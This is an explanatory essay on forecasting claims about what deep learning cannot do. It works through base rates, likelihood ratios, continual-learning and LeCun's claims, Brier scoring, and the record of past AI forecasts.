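The main error to avoid is counting the same evidence in both the base rate and the likelihood ratios. Nearly everyone who claimed in the past that deep learning couldn't do something had seen models fail and could offer an explanation. If 75% of those claims turned out to be wrong, that figure already accounts for the failed tests and the explanations. A reader who starts from 3:1 odds that a new claim is wrong, then divides by 2 for a failed test and by 3 for an ordinary argument, ends up at 1:2, or 33%, when the answer should still be 75%.

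An invented class of 40 claims shows where a ratio ought to come from.

| Feature of the claim | Among the 30 that fell | Among the 10 that stand | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author reported a failed test | 27 | 9 | 0.9/0.9 = 1 |
| The author gave a mechanistic argument | 24 | 8 | 0.8/0.8 = 1 |
| The author predicted the failure before anyone ran the test | 3 | 3 | 0.3/0.1 = 3 |

Failed tests and arguments are common in both groups, so they don't help tell the groups apart, but a prediction made in advance does. Six claims came with such a prediction and three of them fell, which matches the 50% calculated in the steps.

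Nobody has made this table for real claims, so a forecaster has to ask how unusual each piece of evidence would be in the chosen class. Enthusiasts can make the same mistake by raising the 75% because models are improving quickly. The old claims fell when models improved, so the 75% already reflects that improvement. There would be a reason to raise it if models were now improving faster than they did while those claims were falling.

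If an argument implies that a model will fail a test, and the model fails it, the argument and the failure are not independent reasons to believe in the claimed limit.

### Can post-training give language models continual learning?

Commercial language models mostly don't improve from week to week the way a person in a new job does, because their weights, the numbers that hold what they have learned, stay fixed while people use them. Developers may collect feedback, fine-tune a new version and release that, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that the model isn't learning while users are talking to it. The missing ability is called continual learning.

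In a LessWrong post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues mainly about models with fixed weights. He says he is not commenting on whether developers could turn post-training, the training that follows a model's first training on text, into "real" continual learning, but he adds in brackets that "I happen to believe that it isn't possible". In the comments he goes further and says that no closed system of LLMs can come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights.

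#### A refuting result

People use "continual learning" to mean very different things. Red Hat (2025), a software company, published a post about how its engineers had "solved" continual learning in LLMs. They meant the problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on new tasks. When a commenter brought up Doc-to-LoRA, a Sakana AI method in which a second network turns a document directly into changes to a model's weights, Byrnes called such ideas cool but said they were not "real" continual learning. The claim therefore needs a test that both sides accept.

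Byrnes proposed a test of a slightly different claim. He suggested training a model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asking tricky questions the books don't answer directly. He predicted the model would fail, and said nobody had run the experiment. Testing the claim about post-training would require letting the model update its weights as it studies.

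| What to fix | Version for this claim |
|---|---|
| System | A language model whose weights an automatic procedure keeps changing after release |
| Task | Learn a subject that is missing from its original training text, using textbooks and its own attempts, then answer new questions without the books or any notes |
| Threshold | Gain at least half of the marks it was missing before, and keep nine tenths of that gain after learning a second new subject |
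| Attempts | One run on each of three subjects, with success on two |
| Elicitation | Unlimited computing, but nobody writes or picks training examples after release |
| Judge | Specialists from outside the company, who write the questions after the learning has ended |
| Horizon | 31 December 2029 |

The threshold uses a measure from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which tested how much leading models improve over a series of related tasks. A model that scores 20 out of 100 at first and 60 after studying has gained 40 of its 80 missing marks, or half. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, gained 25.4% on this measure.

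The test has to remove the model's notes because they can raise its score without any lasting change in the model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that a model with fixed weights succeeded on 6.4% of tasks without a memory, 10.3% with a store of its own experience, and 28.9% with a store built by a different model, Claude Sonnet. The score therefore depends heavily on which model wrote the notes. The rule against people choosing examples has a similar purpose. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that successive versions of ChatGPT, taken as one system, have clearly learned from the consequences of their mistakes. If that counted, the claim would already have been false when Byrnes made it.

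#### The starting odds

The rates here are opinions, marked "judged" so that readers can replace them. Perhaps 50% of claims that LLMs cannot do some named kind of intellectual work are overturned within three years (judged). For claims that the way LLMs learn rules out some general capacity, such as planning or understanding, perhaps 30% are overturned in that time (judged). Byrnes's claim could belong to either class. Weighting the two equally (judged) gives an average of 40%, or odds of 2:3.

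#### What sets the claim apart

Byrnes's best-developed argument is about depth. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices, which in turn requires understanding simpler concepts. A model with fixed weights has to work through this sequence again for every token it writes, and in Byrnes's view it runs out of layers. He argues that writing notes to itself doesn't help, since the notes are only more text about concepts the model doesn't grasp. A commenter answered that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that later passes start closer to understanding the concept. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain explanations.

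Whoever is right, the argument depends on the weights staying fixed, and the refuting result came from a system whose weights could change. Byrnes leaves open whether a program that gathers data and retrains a model in a loop would supply continual learning. His argument therefore gets a ratio of 1 here (judged). If the claim were that no model with *fixed* weights could pass, a ratio of about 2 would be defensible (judged), because he stated the argument, and the failure it implies, before anyone ran the test.

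The newest experiments bear on the claim. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks from four settings, including a software library and a database. They scored its first attempts at each task, before it could learn from that task.

| How the model could learn | Average success |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 28.8% |
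| Reinforcement learning changed its weights | 37.0% |
| It kept past attempts in its context window | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The second row covers the method the claim is about, post-training that continues on the job. This method helped in 19 of 20 comparisons. A different way of changing the weights, in which the model learned from a better-informed copy of itself, left average success slightly lower than no learning. But these tasks reward knowing where things are in a particular database or library and don't require new concepts.

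The same is true of two other results from the autumn. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave models only broad descriptions of topics. The models wrote their own questions and worked answers, trained on them, and improved in several fields without losing ability in others. Byrnes had said that open-ended setups of this type wouldn't work on LLMs. However, Sick and colleagues measured the gains on standard benchmarks, which cover subjects the models had already encountered.

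In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model with 27 billion weights a programming workspace and its own graded answers to mathematics problems, and let it edit its weights directly. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In the example they print, the unedited model repeats one sentence 549 times and never answers. An edit that stops a model from getting stuck is useful, but it repairs an ability the model already had.

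All three results are more probable if the claim will fall by 2029 than if it will stand. They come from one burst of research using related methods, so they should share a single ratio. That ratio shouldn't be very low, because small gains in familiar subjects would probably have appeared even if new concepts stayed out of reach. A value of 0.6 seems fair (judged).

However, the gains don't yet accumulate over time. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), each of Fan and Liu's sessions started from the original weights, and the model withdrew its edit by the end of five of eight sessions. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or damaged themselves, and by 26 November the newspaper had found no independent replication. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model trained repeatedly on its own output, without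 outside feedback, can build up errors and lose the rarer things it knew. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), notes that repeated self-training brings gains only up to a point, and that self-improvement works best when someone can check the answers easily.

Forgetting is a less serious obstacle than it used to be. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a model that learned tool use, financial questions and biology in turn. One method, which used the model's previous version as a teacher, finished at or above its starting score on all three. But it had trouble with facts that had changed, and three stages are much less than months of study. The difficulty of accumulating gains gets a ratio of 1.5 (judged), because refuting the claim would require a model to accumulate them.

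Several other pieces of evidence get a ratio of 1 because most claims in the class come with something similar. One is disagreement among experts. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected no solution within the next few years and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. Another is the opinion of companies with something to sell. Mark Girolami, whose start-up helps AI systems learn how a business works, told Tech.eu (*Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI*, 2026) that the problem is mainly one of design and not necessarily a limit of the architecture.

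#### The result

The ratios multiply to 1 × 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. Dividing the starting odds of 2:3 by 0.9 gives 0.74:1, a 43% chance that somebody produces the refuting result by the end of 2029. This is only three points above the starting estimate of 40%, because the new successes and the missing accumulation nearly cancel.

The class rate could be 30% or 50%, and the combined ratio could reasonably be anything from 0.6 to 1.5 (judged), so the estimate ranges from 22% to 63%. A reader who had given Byrnes's argument about fixed weights a ratio of 2, and the disagreement among experts a ratio of 1.5, would have reported 20%, which is below this range.

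### Are language models a path to human-level intelligence?

LeCun's broadest claim is harder to evaluate. According to a podcast summary reposted in *Why LLMs will never get us to AGI* (Kim, 2025), he listed synthetic data, post-training and new forms of reinforcement learning as ways to extend LLMs, and concluded that "It's just never going to work." This claim covers much more than training on text alone.

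Three terms in the claim are vague enough that either side could use them to avoid a test. An "LLM" might be a model trained only on text, or a product that also handles images, runs programs and learns by reinforcement. "Human-level" has no agreed threshold. "Path" is the worst of the three. LeCun favours world models, systems that learn to predict how an environment will respond to actions. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), from the NYU Center for Data Science, describes one he co-wrote that adjusts itself while planning. If a future system joined an LLM to a world model and matched people at everything, LeCun could say the LLM was not enough, and his opponents could say it was most of the way there.

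Others can seem to agree with LeCun while claiming something weaker. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had both said LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence. But Fortune quotes Hassabis saying only that today's systems are "nowhere near" it, which is compatible with later LLMs getting there.

Waiting wouldn't settle much either. If there is only a 10% chance that any AI reaches human level by the end of 2029, LeCun's claim will probably still be unrefuted then, even if it is false.

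Part of what LeCun says can't be tested. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". A good performance can't refute this, because you would also expect one if the claim were true.

The rest of the claim can be split into parts. LeCun was more concrete at a 2026 conference, where he said LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" with "real signals, video sensors from industry or whatever" (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He said this is why there are no level-5 cars or domestic robots.

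| Part of the claim | A result that would refute it by the end of 2029 | What could spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are useless on raw signals | A general model finds faults in recordings of industrial machines as well as software built for each machine | The model might simply call that software |
| LLMs cannot run a household robot | A robot whose actions an LLM chooses does ten chores in unfamiliar homes as well as a ten-year-old | Clumsy hands could hide a capable model |
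| LLMs cannot drive anywhere a person can | A car under an LLM's control passes a test on unfamiliar roads in ten countries, with nobody at the wheel | Governments might not permit the test |
| More post-training won't produce human-level ability | A panel named in advance finds that an LLM-based system does the desk work of ten occupations as well as experienced staff | Panel members might disagree about the work |

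#### The part about signals

The first part is the cheapest to test and depends least on hardware and law, but it needs more detail. An independent laboratory could choose five kinds of machine, each with unpublished recordings of vibration, temperature or video. It would give a general model on public sale written instructions and ten labelled examples per machine. The model could write and run its own programs, but it couldn't use a detector that people had trained for the job. It would have to match the specialised software on four of the five machines by 31 December 2029.

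Matching the software a factory already has is a reasonable threshold for a general model, because a factory would hardly use one that was much worse. Doing better than guessing would be enough to make "completely useless" false if taken literally, but LeCun qualified the phrase with "essentially".

Two classes of claims seem relevant. Claims that LLMs fail a named test might be proved wrong within three years 70% of the time (judged). Claims that AI will fail at tasks in the physical world, such as driving a car anywhere, have lasted much longer, and for these the rate might be 20% (judged). With equal weights (judged), the average is 45%, or odds of 0.82:1.

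In a debate reported by The Decoder, LeCun argued that the fundamental problem with LLMs is how they make predictions, one token after another. Claims like this normally come with an argument from architecture, so this one's ratio is 1 (judged). A typical failed test also has a ratio of 1 (judged). For example, Victor Li and colleagues at New York University tested whether models that handle both images and text could follow patients' movements in videos of stroke rehabilitation. According to the university's newsletter, even sophisticated models can struggle to describe how a hand moves.

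The supply of data is more distinctive. Developers can find enormous amounts of text and ordinary video, but companies have little reason to publish recordings of their machines breaking down. This makes the claim less likely to be refuted than the average claim about a named test, so it gets a ratio of 1.5 (judged). Dividing 0.82 by 1.5 gives odds of 0.55:1, a 35% chance of refutation.

The estimate ranges from 11%, using the physical-world class alone and a ratio of 2, to 70%, using the named-test class alone and a ratio of 1. Nearly all of this spread comes from the choice of class, so a reader who wants a better estimate should look up how earlier claims about sensor data turned out before studying LeCun's argument further.

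The estimate is for one part of LeCun's claim, and that part bears only loosely on the whole. Suppose a reader gives the whole claim a 70% chance of being true, and thinks success with signals is half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For the overall chance of success to be 35%, it must be 27% if LeCun is right and 54% if he is wrong. A success would then lower the reader's 70% to 54%, and a failure by 2029 would raise it to 79%. Weighted by the probabilities of success and failure, these two figures average 70%, as they should, so a reader who expects to be more convinced whatever happens has made a mistake.

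### How the answers change

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others fixed. For the horizon, the calculation uses the earlier formula that includes a timescale and assumes no years of failure yet, so the odds of refutation grow in proportion to the time allowed. Every figure depends on the inputs above, which are judgments.

| Change | Continual learning | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 43% | 35% |
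| Only the class with the higher rate | 53% | 61% |
| Only the class with the lower rate | 32% | 14% |
| Combined likelihood ratio halved | 60% | 52% |
| Combined likelihood ratio doubled | 27% | 21% |
| Horizon at the end of 2027 | 20% | 15% |
| Horizon at the end of 2032 | 60% | 52% |

Doubling the time from three years to six doubles the odds, as does halving the ratio. The last row is probably a little high, because the formula assumes every claim is eventually overturned. For continual learning, a factor-of-two disagreement about the evidence matters more than the choice between the two classes, and for signals it matters less.

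If Fan and Liu's method, or a similar one, produced gains that added up over ten sessions, and another group replicated this, the result might be three times as probable if the continual learning claim will fall by 2029 as if it will stand (judged). That would raise the estimated probability that the claim will fall from 43% to 69%. One more paper in which a model improves by a few points in a single session should hardly change the estimate, because the ratio of 0.6 already accounts for such results.

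Someone might also run Byrnes's original experiment, with the textbooks in the context window and the weights fixed. If the model passed, that would seriously weaken his argument about depth and make learning with changeable weights look easier too. A ratio of 0.5 (judged) would then raise the estimate to 60%. If the model failed, the estimate should barely move, because people on both sides of this claim could have expected it to fail with fixed weights.

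For signals, suppose a general model matched the specialised software on one of the five kinds of machine during 2027. A judged ratio of 0.4 would raise the estimate from 35% to 58%. If two more generations of models were no better than today's at following hand movements on video, a judged ratio of 1.5 would lower the estimate from 35% to 27%. A robot that did household chores with a world model and no LLM would not change this estimate, though it would support LeCun's wider view.

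The estimates also fall as time passes. If nobody has produced the refuting result for continual learning by the end of 2028, and nothing else has happened, the same formula gives 14% instead of 43%, because only one of the three years is left.

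## How forecasts about AI limits have scored

The outcome of the continual-learning claim by the end of 2029 will hardly show whether 43% was a good estimate, because it is only one result. To judge whether a forecaster's probabilities deserve trust, you need many that the forecaster wrote down before anyone knew the outcomes.

### Keeping your own record

Each entry needs a result that would refute the claim, a deadline, the probability of refutation by then, and the date you wrote it. If you change your mind, the revision goes on a new dated line and the old line stays. After the deadline, the entry scores 1 if somebody refuted the claim and 0 if nobody did. You can then sort the entries by probability and check whether about 70% of the claims you put at about 70% were refuted.

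The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, sums up a forecasting record in one number. It is the average of the squared differences between each forecast's probability and the outcome. Here are five invented forecasts.

| Claim that no AI system will, by the horizon | Probability of refutation | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a named group theory problem | 90% | 1 | 0.01 |
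| Beat the average person on a new puzzle test | 70% | 1 | 0.09 |
| Fold laundry in ten unfamiliar homes | 60% | 0 | 0.36 |
| Win a named prize for a novel | 30% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Find machine faults as well as specialised software | 20% | 1 | 0.64 |

The squares add up to 1.19, so the score is 1.19/5, or 0.24. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25, so this forecaster looks hardly better than that. But more than half of the total comes from the last claim. If that claim had survived, the score would have been 0.12.

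Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave these five probabilities would score 0.18 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Five outcomes are therefore too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a poor one. Twenty forecasts at 70% are not much better, because a calibrated forecaster has about a 97% chance of seeing between 10 and 18 of the claims (50% to 90%) refuted. With 100 forecasts at 70%, the usual range narrows to between 61% and 79%. These figures assume independent outcomes, but one new model may refute a dozen claims in a week.

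The Brier score also depends on how well you distinguish claims that will expire from those that won't. Giving each of Queen and Zou's 50 findings the same 44% chance of expiring scores 0.246. Suppose a reader had instead split them into 25 findings at 68%, of which 17 expired, and 25 at 20%, of which 5 did. Those forecasts would have been just as well calibrated but would have had a better score of 0.189.

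Averaging your score over time, as forecasting tournaments do, gives you credit for changing your mind early. Say you give a claim a 20% chance of being refuted, raise that to 80% after six months, and somebody refutes it two years after your first estimate. Your score is 0.64 for a quarter of the period and 0.04 for the rest, or 0.19 overall. If you had waited 18 months before raising the estimate, you would have had a worse score of 0.49.

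### What the Good Judgment Project tested

The best evidence on whether people can learn to forecast comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams estimated the chances of political and economic events, such as a Russian missile test by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Tetlock (2015) reports in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in the first two years. Nobody has a comparable record for claims about what deep learning cannot do.

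The project randomly assigned its volunteers to a training course of no more than an hour or to a control group. In the first year, one course taught probability, including how to use base rates and average several estimates. The other taught people to work through scenarios by questioning their assumptions, identifying the main causes and imagining the best and worst cases. The project later merged the courses and added some political science.

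| Year | Course | Trained forecasters | Control group | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenarios | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3 | Combined, with political science | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4 | Much the same as year 3 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

A gain of 10% is modest, but still good for an hour's reading. The project used Brier's original formula, which also counts the squared error for the opposite outcome and so doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. On that scale, a forecaster who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, as Kokotajlo (2019) calculates in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A score 10% lower is equivalent to being 83% confident and right 83% of the time. The trained group did better in all four years, though some of the gain may have come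 from effort, because in some years trained people updated each forecast more often.

The evidence about reference classes in particular is weaker. In the fourth year, whenever trained forecasters explained a forecast, the project asked them to tick which of ten principles they had used. Comparison classes, the project's name for reference classes, were the only principle with a clear link to better scores. But the forecasters chose when to use them, and perhaps the better forecasters used them more often. Post-mortems were linked to worse scores, probably because people write them after a bad forecast.

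The first year's results are also a reason to be cautious about the outside view, because the scenario course, which mostly taught the inside view, worked as well as the probability course. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together also improved accuracy.

Kokotajlo finds further support for the outside view in an earlier tournament, in which simple trend extrapolations beat all the experts. Two years later, in his post on the term "outside view", he warned against treating trends and reference classes as one method. They can give very different answers about a new AI claim. For example, a reference class of past claims about household robots may suggest a low chance of success, while a graph of this year's robot scores suggests a high one.

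Some of this may carry over to AI. In both fields, people forecast one-off events that they are tempted to call unprecedented, and an outside judge can say whether each event happened. Forecasters' accuracy also persisted, with a correlation of 0.65 between a person's results from one year to the next, and people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others. Kokotajlo thinks this suggests general skills.

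But IARPA's questions had to resolve in more than a month and less than a year, and its staff picked ones for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. Claims about AI limits often cover many years, and the people making them pick the tasks. Forecasters can usually do quite well in politics by assuming that little will change, but that assumption has worked poorly for AI benchmarks.

### Forecasts of AI benchmarks

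In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record on questions like IARPA's) took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions have now resolved. The resolved questions about AI included four benchmarks, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

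| AI result that came about | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results were far from independent, since the same advances in language models probably caused them all. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied odds of about 32,000 to 1 against all four, and the experts' figures about 500 to 1. If they were completely dependent, the table contains only one surprise, with a probability of about 10% by the superforecasters' figures or 25% by the experts'.

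These forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and readers can get a similar benefit by averaging their own figure with other people's.

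The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 it asked how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark's problems change, so later scores may be lower, but the institute says the question will still resolve at 33% or more.

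A commenter under the institute's post pointed out that the set has only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, for three different problems in total. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%. The median expert's forecast of the recorded score was clearly too low, but the gap in the models' underlying ability could have been small.

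The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a higher figure of 53% for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025. His number and the institute's may refer to different sets of problems, but both are far above 14%. Todd took part in the survey, and his own forecasts were also too low. He expected 23% on this benchmark by the end of 2026, and 32% on FrontierMath. FrontierMath scores reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

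The forecasts for METR's time horizon also went out of date quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

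Readers of the website AI Digest did much better. The site began collecting their forecasts at the end of 2024, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Starting score, counting OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result |
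|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On every row, the median was more accurate than assuming no change would have been. Participants who expected human-level machines before 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so a person's general view of AI was a poor guide to how well they forecast benchmarks one year ahead.

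Todd gives two reasons his own forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points. On a benchmark that models are only beginning to solve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of success. Someone who expects a score of 10% to rise next to 12% will usually be too low.

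### Deadlines for success that passed

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects one failed forecast from each of 23 well-known people, made between 1950 and 2025. All but one predicted success too early. The exception is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers couldn't play competent chess, then lost to a chess program in 1967.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a forecast about radiology with a deadline of 2021. Radiologists were still in short supply in 2025 and were using AI as an aid. That refutes a forecast that AI would replace them, but not one that it would read scans better than they do. A promise of a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could is also still unmet, and a taxi service limited to a few cities wouldn't fulfil it.

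We can't use the list to estimate how often optimists are wrong, because it includes only failed forecasts. Nearly all of them were too early, which is unsurprising because a forecast that something will happen by a date can fail only that way. Keenable also warns that several entries are vague or conditional. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, disputed a magazine quotation that had him predicting human-level AI within three to eight years, but other writers still repeat it as fact.

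There is some evidence of how late recent forecasts of AI success come true. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but a later assessment found that large companies put the figure at about 25% to 30%. Looking back over 18 months, Todd judges that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. This is one writer's judgment, and it covers a period of unusually fast progress.

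Forecasts about AI's effects on the world have been both too low and too high. Participants in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Two people who revised their own claims

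In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic, looked back at talks he had given between about 2018 and 2021. He had thought of language models as toys with no practical use, even after GPT-3 appeared. Around 2021 he was fairly certain that training a model to predict the next token wouldn't produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs, or any internal model of the world. Later systems did far better than he had expected, and he writes in the essay that he was wrong.

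Carlini asks readers who believe in a fundamental limit to name in advance a capability that would change their minds if a model showed it. He suggests several, such as learning a new board game from its rules alone, and notes that models had already partly achieved some of them. He also says he would become much more sceptical of rapid progress if, within a year or two, no paper or product showed how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one.

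Forecasts about AI limits would be more useful with numbers, because a phrase like "fairly certain" can't be given a Brier score. Carlini recommends wide error bars, and says he wouldn't be surprised if, within three to five years, models outdid experts at most intellectual work, or if they had only become cheaper and somewhat better. Almost any outcome between these two would be consistent with this view. He has built a small application in which people can record forecasts and follow how their beliefs change. If a user enters 15% for the first outcome and 20% for the second, those forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known.

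The forecaster Robert de Neufville revised a more specific claim, which he made in 2025, that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting competition, and he concluded in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that they had come close to the best humans. He thinks the original claim was probably true when he made it. He had also suspected that language models were the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights, but he has dropped that argument since they began solving open mathematical problems. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the new conclusion, but the competition's ranking is public.

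### How large a correction to make

Readers who estimate by feel how likely a model is to pass a named test probably guess too low, as the experts did. A cautious calculation suggests roughly how far to raise the estimate. It treats the four AI benchmark results from the 2022 tournament as a single event that experts gave a 25% chance. It starts by assuming that the right odds for such an event are equally likely to be a quarter, half, one, two or four times the experts' odds. Since the event happened, Bayes' rule gives the next event that experts put at 25% a probability of 40%, which is twice the odds. Counting the four results as two independent events raises that to 47%.

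Doubling the odds of refutation is therefore a reasonable default for claims about tests with a clear score. This raises a probability of 10% to 18%, and one of 50% to 67%. For a new claim, it has the same effect as halving the timescale m in the formula for years without success.

This correction is needed only for estimates that come from intuition or from a survey of experts. A refutation rate from a count of past claims already includes the effect of improving models. An estimate that extends the recent trend in a benchmark's scores doesn't need the correction either, since the AI Digest participants' forecasts were not consistently too low.

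Promises that AI will take over a whole job, or work safely everywhere without supervision, need the opposite correction, toward later dates. The list of missed deadlines doesn't show how much later. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "within a year" as one to three years, but his evidence comes mostly from software and mathematics, so a promise about hospitals or roads may well need longer. This supports a sceptic who says that AI won't replace radiologists by 2030, but not one who says that AI won't beat them on a set of test scans by then.

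There is almost no track record for adjusting claims that deep learning can never do something. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100, so a good score on dated claims doesn't make someone an authority on "never". One result on distant limits comes from a December 2024 survey, cited by Todd, in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics around 2054. If the Navier–Stokes proof from September 2026 holds up, that forecast was nearly 28 years too late.

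Collins's claim is not about a benchmark or a job. He accepts that computers can handle mathematical problems with fixed rules, so the error about mathematics counts only slightly against him. A reader should keep the estimate that the reference class and the evidence give for his claim, with a wide range around it.
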